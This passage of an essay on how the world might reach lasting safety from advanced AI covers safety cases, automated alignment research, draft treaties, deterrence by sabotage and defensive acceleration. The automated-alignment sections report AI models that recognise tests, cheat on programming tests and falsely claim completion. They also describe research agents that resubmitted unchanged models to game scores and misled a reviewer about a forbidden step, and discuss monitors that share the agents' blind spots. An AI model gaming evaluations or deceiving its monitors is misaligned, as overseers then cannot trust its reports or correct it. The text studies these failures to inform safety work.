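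Verified software could still make a country much harder to attack, and AI that writes proofs may make it possible to produce such software with little effort. But these proofs would cover firewalls and power grids, and wouldn't establish what goals a superintelligence has. Even for simpler products, Ammann lists the transfer of proofs between organisations as an unsolved problem. The recipient needs good reason to believe that a proof describes the system actually in use, while the provider may want to keep the details secret.

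### Safety cases

Without a proof, a developer can offer a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence might include behavioural tests, attempts by hired attackers to provoke bad behaviour, and interpretability research, which aims to infer a model's reasoning or goals from its internal workings. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that such evidence can support numerical limits on risk. For instance, if two independent safeguards each fail once in 100 cases, both will fail only once in 10,000.

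Combining several tests gives much less protection if their misses are not independent. Suppose that three tests each miss a dangerous system 10 percent of the time. If the misses are independent, all three tests will miss it once in 1,000 cases. Now suppose that half of each test's misses have a shared cause that defeats all three at once, such as the system's ability to recognise a test. Each test still misses 10 percent of the time, but all three will now miss the system in about one case in 20, fifty times as often.

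A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Dalrymple and colleagues regard this as a basic weakness of testing, because a test always differs somehow from real use and a capable system may notice the difference. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine an automated researcher that reveals a test to the model simply by naming the file "scheming_test.py". A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, but models also pick up on much subtler signs of who wrote a text, and human reviewers might not think to look for them.

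Interpretability could help because it does not rely on the model's behaviour. In principle, researchers might extract the procedure a model has learned, rewrite it as readable code and prove that the code is safe. They would then not need a separate model of the world, but Dalrymple and colleagues suspect that this approach will often be harder than building one, since a skill can be far more complicated than its setting. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody has written down in readable form everything a strong chess program has learned. For now, measurements of a model's internals are another indirect sign of alignment, and a safety case still needs an argument that they are reliable.

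Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the British government's AI Security Institute, think this last step is where safety cases are most likely to go wrong. Researchers can't safely test a superintelligence by giving it the chance to do great harm, so they measure honesty in conversation, or try their methods on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning that it has no clear standard of success and that human judgement on it is systematically flawed. Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light waves until experiments corrected them, but a mistaken safety case might lead to the release of a misaligned system before anyone could correct the mistake.

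### Alignment research done by AI

A safety case covers one system, so a secure state would need a new case for every successor. People may not keep up, so many researchers hope that AI will do the work. Bowkis and colleagues describe the plan as a chain in which people first establish that one AI agent is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden objective. That agent helps them show that its successor is safe, the successor does the same for the next, and people hand over more of the research at each step. The plan aims to ensure that no agent ever has to assess the safety of one much more capable than itself.

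Small errors build up along such a chain. If each assessment has a 99 percent chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that 20 in a row are right is about 82 percent. Later assessments may also be less reliable than the first. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI research will contain errors that are harder to find than human ones, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents built from the same data and model will tend to make the same mistakes, and in time they may offer arguments that no person can follow.

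AI models already misbehave on some difficult tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time when given impossible programming tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29 percent of samples. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. One is to train agents on work that people can check and hope that their good behaviour carries over to work that people can't. The other is to break hard judgements into easier ones, as in debates between AI systems, but existing methods have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share the same weaknesses.

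*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the most encouraging experiment so far. Working with Anthropic, the researchers asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, power seeking and flattering agreement with the user. Five agents worked in parallel on each misbehaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up, and a separate monitor inspected the code. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. Agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

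For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents never saw. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and, in almost every case, to Petri, an automated audit that tests a model through adversarial conversations. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair contest, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

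Another experiment came closer to the chain that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65 percent on the Petri audit, against 72 percent for the released model. However, the agent was optimising for the Petri audit itself, so the score is weaker evidence than in the main study, where the audit was a separate test.

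The results show that AI can already do useful alignment work for about $4 an hour when people can specify and measure the failure. They are much weaker evidence that anyone can verify alignment. In comparison runs on flattering agreement, the full set-up closed only 23 to 29 percent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Agents also cannot work on failures that nobody has thought to measure, and those are the failures most likely to undermine a safety case.

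The agents also cheated, and a monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4 percent). In most of these cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step. Chen and colleagues did not report any of the flagged methods as the best. But the 2.4 percent includes only the cheating they caught, and Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed each case. If the agents and the monitor share a blind spot, as Bowkis and colleagues fear, the monitor would miss the mistakes that matter most. Chen and colleagues also warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

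### Keeping the safety range ahead

In Carlsmith's model, development is safe while a developer's capability frontier stays inside its safety range. All this research must therefore keep the range growing at least as fast as the frontier for as long as the frontier moves. As an invented example, suppose the range starts two units ahead and grows by one unit a year, while the frontier grows by one and a half. The frontier leaves the range after four years. If the developer begins with a one-year pause and continues its safety research, this happens in year seven instead. A pause delays the crossing by more than its own length, but the frontier still grows faster than the range once the pause ends.

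There is some reason to expect the frontier to advance faster than alignment. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each needed only half an hour of training. More serious failures may appear only after an AI has worked alone for days, and studying them would take many long runs. Capability research gets quicker feedback, since a developer can usually see at once whether a model has become better at programming. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will keep improving but fall behind.

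Developers also have to know the limit of the range of capabilities they can develop safely. A mistaken safety case sets that limit too high, and the developer then exceeds the real limit while believing itself safe. Carlsmith notes that one company's caution does not make the others cautious, but that developers can reduce the danger by sharing safety methods and tests, so that a discovery by one widens the safe range for all. He also warns against focusing too much on provable safety and neglecting less elegant methods that might work sooner.

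### Competition among nearly aligned systems

According to one pessimistic argument, even if these efforts mostly succeed, within roughly 10 to 80 years most biological humans would die out or have to give up much of what makes them human. On this argument, that would happen even if superintelligent systems were fairly kind to people, experiments on weaker AI were a good guide to stronger AI, and defensive systems stopped runaway AI before it spread, as long as nobody had completely solved alignment and no government or coalition was in charge.

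The argument rests on ideas about digital evolution associated with the economist Robin Hanson. AI systems can copy and modify themselves, and at least a few will try to gather as many resources as they can. While the solar system has plenty of unused material, the others can leave the Earth alone without falling behind. Once that material runs out, the systems that took the most will have the most power, and their copies will also try to gather as much as they can. Kindness towards people uses resources and brings no advantage in this contest, so it gradually disappears.

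A simple calculation shows how "decades" could be right. Suppose acquisitive systems start with one-thousandth of all resources, and their holdings grow by a third each year relative to everyone else's. They will hold half of all resources after 24 years. If their advantage is only 5 percent a year, it will take about 142 years. The timing depends on the size of this yearly advantage, which nobody knows.

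One objection is that superintelligent systems would foresee this and agree to prevent it. On this argument, they could do so only while the systems that care about people are still strong enough to enforce an agreement. That might not be long, because minds that think a thousand times faster than people would go through a thousand years of cultural change in one year. Another objection is that evolution needs variation, and software, unlike living things, can avoid it by making exact copies of itself and checking them for errors. If the original systems were fully aligned and wanted to stay that way, their values might hardly drift.

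The second objection seems strong to me only if the systems are fully aligned at the start, as it assumes. Partly aligned systems might alter themselves on purpose, and their owners might alter them to gain an advantage. So the argument shows that alignment good enough for daily use may not last under competition, though it does not establish that people will die out within decades.

### What alignment secures alone

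A truly aligned superintelligence would remove the danger of that particular system turning on people. It would also provide what Carlsmith calls "transition benefits", such as help with designing the next generation safely, negotiating between governments and deciding what to do next. He considers these more important than any other benefit of superintelligence, but they depend on how its owners use it. He points out that a totalitarian regime could have full access to a safe superintelligence and use it mainly for bad ends.

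An aligned system also does not stop anyone from building an unaligned one. Even if one DNA supplier could guarantee that it would never fill a dangerous order, a customer it refused could go to a supplier without that guarantee. Similarly, a certificate of alignment covers only the systems submitted for checking.

Carlsmith's partial answer is that almost nobody wants to lose control of their own AI. A developer who builds a misaligned superintelligence is likely to be among its victims, so most developers would use safe methods if these were cheap, well understood and freely shared. This self-interest makes alignment easier to spread than disarmament, where a state may gain by keeping its weapons. Carlsmith asks only that safe methods be cheap enough to prevent a loss of control under the competition that actually exists. But some developers will not believe in the danger, some will wrongly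 think they have dealt with it, and a few, like Aum Shinrikyo, may want to do harm. If a thousand groups could build a dangerous system and 99 percent of them used verified methods, ten would remain. Somebody would have to keep those ten from getting the means to build one, or be able to withstand what they built.

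## International institutions that could last

If all ten of those groups lived in one country with a capable and worried government, its police could probably deal with them. An international institution becomes necessary when the groups live in several countries, or when one of them is a government. Such an institution could either stop anyone from building superintelligence for as long as the danger lasts, or supervise a gradual approach to it and allow each step once it is safe enough. Prohibition mostly requires inspectors who can find large collections of chips and check what runs on them. Supervision also requires experts who can judge the world's most advanced models, which governments do not like showing to their rivals.

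### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom made the general case for such institutions in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one mainly by luck. A nuclear bomb happens to need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If anyone could have made a bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery, cities would probably not have survived the discovery.

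His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require all the major states to act together.
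- People's motives vary so widely that a few of them would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom counts the death of 15 percent of the world's people as devastation, so his hypothesis covers many disasters that are not existential catastrophes.

The remedy for a technology that could destroy civilization depends on who might use it. If mass destruction becomes easy enough for individuals, they have to be stopped before they act, which Bostrom calls preventive policing. If the danger comes from powerful states, for example because a new weapon rewards whoever strikes first, policing does not help and global governance is needed. AI could present either problem. While only a few governments and companies can afford to build superintelligence, the main task is to restrain them. If it became cheap to build, the same institution would have to monitor everyone.

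Bostrom's most extreme example of preventive policing is a world where everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software screens the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He presents this as an illustration of what some technologies might require and warns that a tyrant could misuse it. He does not claim to know that any possible technology would by default destroy the civilization that invents it. He argues that humanity would need global governance and preventive policing if one would, but he leaves open whether a world with both would keep them. Anyone proposing such a world as a secure state has to answer that question separately.

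### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for AI comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles to hold back superintelligence, potentially for decades.

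The treaty would be open to every country, but the United States and China would run it as the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only by consensus. The council would appoint the head of a technical body that tracks chips, inspects data centres and proposes changes to the rules. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

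The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations, or FLOP, a developer uses to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal. This is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, so the treaty would forbid anyone to repeat work that companies had already done.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must submit their code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
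- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.

A separate rule forbids using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. The treaty also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make cheating easier to hide. Scher and colleagues consider this ban regrettable but unavoidable, since better methods would otherwise undermine the limits on computing. They think it is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview them, and governments could protect those who report violations.

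So that the limits could be verified, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a declared site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private owners would be affected. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Anyone cheating would therefore need a much larger cluster, which is easier to detect. Members would update their chip registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. If the council approved an inspection of a suspected site, the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

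Enforcement begins with a formal complaint, which the accused country must answer within five days, and goes on to sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The attacking member must publicly state its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and the other members agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

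A country may leave on 12 months' notice, but during that year it must surrender or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It can still be attacked if it later tries to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say they could not readily find terms this strict in earlier treaties. They are thinking of North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

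The draft treaty is weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The council needs consensus to order an inspection, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. A veto would not hide much, because each country runs its own intelligence effort alongside the technical body and receives everything the body learns. But the other country would be left with sanctions, sabotage and force, the same remedies it would have without a treaty. The treaty mainly gives the two countries an agreed definition of cheating and a much better chance of catching it.

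### Phases and tools

The campaign group ControlAI also wants to prohibit superintelligence, but it does not support a ban on building data centres in the United States. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue that developers could still create dangerous systems abroad or in existing data centres, and that acting alone would weaken America economically and militarily.

ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), has three phases. In the first phase, safety, national governments prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years. They license powerful AI and forbid some abilities that could lead to a loss of control, such as improving other AI systems or breaking out of a controlled environment. In the second, stability, a treaty creates an international safety commission, a tribunal and a shared laboratory called GUARD. In the third, flourishing, scientists develop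 a real understanding of intelligence and use it to build transformative AI that stays under human control.

The plan therefore starts with prohibition and moves towards supervision. The shared laboratory gives countries a reason to join and stay, since members would benefit from its work and lose their share if they left. The order of the phases is a weak point, because the first phase depends on national laws while international competition is still at full strength. A government that restrained its own companies for several years before a treaty took effect would run the risk that Leahy and Alfour describe for data centres.

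In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and high intelligence. He would forbid systems that have all three at a high level and allow "tool AI" that lacks at least one of them. A program that predicts protein structures better than any chemist would remain legal because, although highly intelligent, it is neither general nor autonomous.

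Aguirre would reinforce this with caps of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running one. The training cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, which reflects how much of AI he hopes to keep. Developers would face strict liability for systems near the forbidden combination and lighter rules for safer ones. Verification would rely heavily on the chips themselves. Carlsmith lists several of the mechanisms Aguirre discusses, including chips that report their location, connect only to approved chips or meter their own use. Aguirre expects the United States and China to adopt the caps out of self-interest, since neither could control the systems the caps rule out. He expects them to extend the caps to other countries through the chip supply.

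Under the proposal, countries would give up less than under MIRI's treaty, so they would have less reason to leave. However, it is hard to keep tools from being turned into agents. A company can add autonomy to a general model by writing software that lets it act repeatedly on its own output, which takes far less computing than training the model. Carlsmith also suspects that people would lose more by giving up the forbidden systems than Aguirre hopes.

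### Why supervision is harder than prohibition

A national regulator can supervise competing companies without taking over their work. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and manufacturers show it confidential designs because they trust it not to share them. Carlsmith thinks a similar system could work for AI within one country, but he sees no neutral party that could do the job between rival powers. If America submits a safety case to a body with Chinese staff, it has to assume that its methods will soon reach Beijing, where a secret project might use them.

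*AI 2040*, a scenario released by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a deal in which companies may invent new algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the underlying view is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

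Publishing everything would solve Carlsmith's problem, but he expects national security officials to resist it because the leading country would have to give away its lead. Every secret project could also learn from the published research. A prohibition avoids both difficulties because there is no new frontier research to share, but it gives developers no way to proceed. Carlsmith would rather have rules that apply again at each new level of capability, with a standard that developers can meet. He doubts that a ban without such a standard could hold for several decades.

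### Where four paths lead

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), an earlier research agenda also by MIRI researchers, compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. It rates how much each one risks loss of control, misuse, war and bad lock-in, in which harmful values or institutions become permanent.

| Scenario | Where it leads | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
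|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | A worldwide halt until researchers have good reason to think progress is safe, then cautious development | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | American control over AI development worldwide, unless the government changes course | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | No stable end; governments step in as AI becomes strategically important | High | High | Medium | Medium |
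| Threat of Sabotage | Slow progress while rivals can see and disrupt each other's work, ideally followed by a verified agreement | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The "off switch" in the first scenario is the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping AI development on demand. Barnett and Scher point out that people who disagree about whether to halt could still agree to build it. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and both already favoured a halt.

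None of the four paths ends in existential security. The national project might produce a lasting order, but only if the American government keeps its lead, avoids war, aligns its AI and does not abuse the resulting power. Barnett and Scher prefer a halt, but they list "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks. A halt is temporary, though it could be long, and what comes afterwards depends on the conditions for lifting it. While it lasts, its strength depends on what stops members from leaving.

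### Why a country might choose to stay

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith argues that it may be closer to a stag hunt. In that game, hunters can catch a stag only by working together, and each does best to join the hunt if the others will. He imagines two countries facing these risks:

- If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50 percent chance of extinction. Otherwise, your country leads the world.
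- If the rival builds it first, there is a 60 percent chance of extinction. Otherwise, the rival leads the world.
- If neither rushes, the chance of extinction falls to 10 percent, and the resulting world order lies somewhere between the other two.

If the rival races, it is better to race too, because winning is both safer and more rewarding than losing. But if the rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and the prize may not be worth that risk.

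Whether it is worth it depends on how bad a world led by the rival would be. For illustration, suppose extinction is worth 0, a world led by the rival 0.5 and a world led by your country 1. Suppose also that a shared order is worth 0.75, halfway between the last two, and that each country is equally likely to win if both race. Your country's expected results are then as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
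|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| You race | 0.50 | 0.35 |

In a stag hunt, each country does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint and an all-out race are both stable. A country does better by holding back if it thinks the rival is at least 46 percent likely to do the same. If it values a world led by the rival at only 0.25, it needs to be at least 76 percent confident. If it values that world below about 0.11, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the game is no longer a stag hunt.

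Imperfect verification can therefore be useful, because it only has to raise each side's confidence above the threshold. The calculation also shows why leaders' opinions of each other matter so much. Carlsmith warns that assuming the worst can be self-fulfilling, since a country that expects betrayal will race, and a rival that sees it racing is more likely to race too.

He also stresses that leaders' beliefs may be mistaken. Suppose a government thinks that racing alone carries a 5 percent risk of extinction and mutual restraint a 1 percent risk. It would hold back only if it thought a world led by its rival would be at least 92 percent as good as one it led itself, and few governments believe that. The stag hunt can begin only if both governments take the danger seriously, and their successors must continue to do so.

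### Deterrence by sabotage

Threats might restrain a government that does not believe in the danger. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a system of threats they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Under it, any state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They might secretly corrupt its training runs or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres. The three think the major powers are already in this position, because large AI projects are easy to damage.

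Mutual deterrence through sabotage is attractive because it requires very little trust between states. Carlsmith sees a serious advantage in the system growing out of existing rivalries, but it seems to him dangerously unstable because a country might develop good defences against sabotage. Barnett and Scher add that states must be able to see each other's projects. Security therefore has to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough to let a rival government in. Projects are easy to see and sabotage while frontier training takes many thousands of chips in large buildings. This would become harder if training spread across many small sites or moved underground.

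There is also no obvious point at which an ordinary AI project becomes a bid for dominance. A state that strikes too early may start a war over a commercial data centre, but if it waits, it may act too late. A treaty would help by defining that point in advance, and the Protective Actions in the MIRI draft are an attempt to do so.

### Data centres as hostages

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* goes further by deliberately keeping sabotage easy. Under "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", America puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China can easily destroy them, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips also need regular encrypted permission from the other to keep running. If either side cheats, both expect to lose their computers.

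Scher and colleagues discuss similar devices as optional additions to their treaty, including kill switches that would let each superpower shut down the other's chips. They leave these devices out of the draft to keep deterrence to a minimum. *AI 2040* needs stronger control over its members because it lets them keep building data centres during the slowdown.

In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson objects to this growth in computing power. He compares the new data centres to flammable buildings that people put up to study a fire they have stopped at the city gates. The fire is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software without needing more chips. In the scenario, computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an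 intelligence explosion about five times faster. The explosion would therefore be 25 times faster than without the deal if the deal broke down in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it broke down in 2040. A year's progress could then take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second.

A cheat could also start using every published algorithm the consortium had banned, and more countries and companies would have enough chips to try. Anyone who feared that a rival was about to cheat would have a strong reason to cheat first.

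How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the deal. Davidson says that if an intelligence explosion is coming anyway and is 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it faster adds little risk. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented the explosion and the risk of extinction was 10 percent, the deal could create a new danger.

The AI Futures Project's main reply is the threat of destruction itself, as *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* notes. A large stock of chips is less dangerous if it would not survive the end of the deal. Davidson gives three reasons to doubt that it would be gone in time:

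- Inspectors might need several days to detect a violation, by which time the explosion could be over. The cheat could also have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for flaws in the inspections.
- The cheat might have disabled the shutdown mechanism and prepared to send troops to defend its data centres. With three major powers the geography becomes harder still, because America could no longer destroy Europe's computers without China's help if some of them stood within China's reach and not its own.
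- The other side might choose not to carry out the threat.

Davidson worries most about the last of these. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds fire because it expects the other to retaliate. If China discovered that America was cheating, it would have the same reason not to attack American data centres, since it would expect to lose its own in return. The exchange would also worsen China's position in the race that followed. Davidson notes that under the plan both countries keep older chips in storage, where the threat can't reach them. China would have more than half as much computing power as America in 2040, but only a tenth as much if both sides lost everything except these stored chips. An attack would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheating country could rebuild, and by then these would make up most of the physical economy.

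The scenario partly answers this. If the deal collapses, America and Canada move to seize the Chinese data centres in Canada, and China blows them up to keep them out of American hands. A side that seized chips would gain from them, so neither side would have to ruin itself to punish the other. But each side would have to act within days of the breach, and the cheat's lead might be decisive by then. Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval, which raises the question of how much enforcement to hand over to machines.

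Davidson also suggests freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. Cheats would then have much less computing power to use. Governments that changed their minds could build more chips later, whereas destroying valuable data centres would be very hard politically. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Software progress may also produce models that reason in ways people cannot read, while developers with more chips could run larger models whose reasoning stays legible. Davidson is unsure which course is safer overall. He supports the basic idea of *AI 2040* and would start by allowing software progress, because that choice is easier to reverse.

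His third objection is the most important one for whether anything can hold a party that wants to leave. A party's threat to destroy much of its own economy is credible only if its leaders still think an intelligence explosion would be worse. Hostages can make cheating more damaging to the cheater, but the parties still need to share a fear of an intelligence explosion, as they do in the stag hunt.

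### The five tests

Changes of leadership are the most predictable strain on any of these institutions. In the earlier example, one country's leaders had slightly better than an even chance of keeping a safeguard for five centuries. A treaty that needed two such countries would have only about a 29 percent chance of lasting that long. Scher and colleagues would require both superpowers to agree before their proposed limits could be weakened. This protects the limits from short-lived political shifts, but it does not stop either country from leaving. The treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles also had unlimited duration, but the United States withdrew in 2019, after 32 years, citing Russian violations. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

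The hardest test for a rule based on computing power is that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed. Carlsmith calculates that, at the recent rate of improvement in algorithms, a group with 1 percent of the leader's computing power would take about four and a half years to catch up with a leader who had stopped. Banning the research would slow this down, but he points out that the surveillance needed to be confident that people were obeying the ban would be much more frightening than counting chips. Over time, an institution designed to restrain a few powerful states could need something like the preventive policing that Bostrom describes.

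A determined defector would look for chips the inspectors had missed. Suppose the world had 20 million advanced chips and inspectors traced 99 percent of them. The missing 200,000 would be far more than the 16 that MIRI's treaty allows without monitoring. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project in its scenario would have less than a 10 percent chance of staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win, and concludes that such a project would not be worth attempting. A reader replied that China might gain from slowing America down, and so might sign the deal and run a secret project anyway. If seven projects each had an independent 10 percent chance of success, the odds that at least one succeeded would be slightly better than even.

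The inspections in the MIRI draft could also weaken slowly, because the members of the Executive Council fund the technical body that inspects them. A council member that wanted weaker inspections could stay in the treaty and pay late, veto changes to the rules, and object to capable candidates for director. This would be easier if the treaty succeeded, because after thirty years without a catastrophe, voters would have trouble seeing what the money was for. A review conference every three years lets the other members complain, but only the council can act on their complaints.

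Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would probably not survive the discovery of a different route to AI that needed far fewer chips. The director of the technical body could tighten the limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both superpowers approved it. A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, might be worse, because it could put the United States and China, the treaty's two indispensable members, on opposite sides. All the designs that rely on cooperation between the two countries share this weakness.

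An international institution could be valuable even if it worked only for a limited time. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition focused on computing power could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, and possibly a good deal longer. To provide existential security, the coalition would have to renew its members' commitment generation after generation, even as the AI it forbids became easier to build.

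### The state of real institutions

Governments had built almost none of this by the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its terms concern how a company checks its own work, so a company could meet all of them while training ever larger models.

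The international talks are at an even earlier stage. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Reuters reported that China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments are due to hold their next exchange by November. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. There is now a U.S. government body responsible for the subject, but the appointment places no limit on AI development.

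Scher and colleagues describe stages by which the two countries might work up to a treaty. The first consists of joint declarations and early monitoring. In the second, the governments set up secure lines of communication, disclose their most consequential systems to each other in confidence and give notice before large training runs. Negotiations on verified limits begin only in the third. The incident channel resembles the secure lines of communication in the second stage.

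The technical preparations will also take time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chips that inspectors could monitor remotely even if a capable state tried to interfere, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress. Until then, inspectors would need physical access to the data centres, and governments would need a much stronger reason to let them in. On 26 September, the day after announcing the dialogue, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". A Chinese official reasoning through the stag hunt would have to consider that statement when estimating how likely the United States is to hold back.

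## Defence that outpaces attack

Civilisation could survive a few reckless developers who escape every treaty if everyone else can withstand what they build. In this secure state, dangerous AI may exist somewhere, but it cannot do irreparable harm because the people and AI systems defending against it are better equipped and stay that way. The offence-defence balance, which measures how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker, must stay favourable to defenders in every field where an attack could end civilisation. This state does not require a world authority or a ban that can be enforced everywhere.

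### Defensive acceleration

The best-known version comes from Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023). Buterin asked people on three social media platforms whether they would rather see a dangerous technology monopolised or delayed by ten years. Whichever monopolist he named, they overwhelmingly chose delay. He is uneasy about both options. A monopoly on AI could let a handful of people keep control of a country for ever, and a decade's delay would mean more deaths, since better food, sanitation and medicine have saved far more people over the past century than its wars killed. He would rather choose which technologies are developed first. New technology often fixes problems that earlier technology caused, as it did with London's smog, but only because people work to fix them.

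Buterin calls his programme d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, and "acc" for acceleration. His *d/acc* (2025) defines it as building technologies that shift the balance towards defence without handing more power to central authorities. He thinks defence and decentralisation belong together because small, free communities can survive where defence is easy, as in Switzerland. Where attack is easy, he expects either constant danger or a protector who takes permanent control.

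The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said his plan would be fine with fifty years to carry it out, but human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence three years after that. He replied with two measures to gain time. One is legal liability for harm done with AI, which could extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks. The other is a pause button. Makers of industrial AI chips would add a component that stops the chip unless it receives weekly signatures from three international bodies. Withholding the signatures could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

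Buterin describes both measures as stopgaps, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. He thinks people should use the time a pause gives them to build better defences.

A more modest argument for the same state requires only that safe systems greatly outnumber unsafe ones. If AI of roughly human ability turns out to be easy to align, most such systems will be safe, and their owners can use them to find security holes, study the dangers and enforce standards. Each success makes it harder for a misaligned system to gain resources, so the advantage may reinforce itself. On this view, a misaligned AI facing poor odds might not attack. The argument depends on alignment being easy at first, which its supporters consider plausible but nobody has shown.

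### Copying the attacker's strategy

Why should having more AI be enough? Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, set out the premise that such hopes need. Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed it as something one might assume for the sake of an argument. The reasoning runs as follows:

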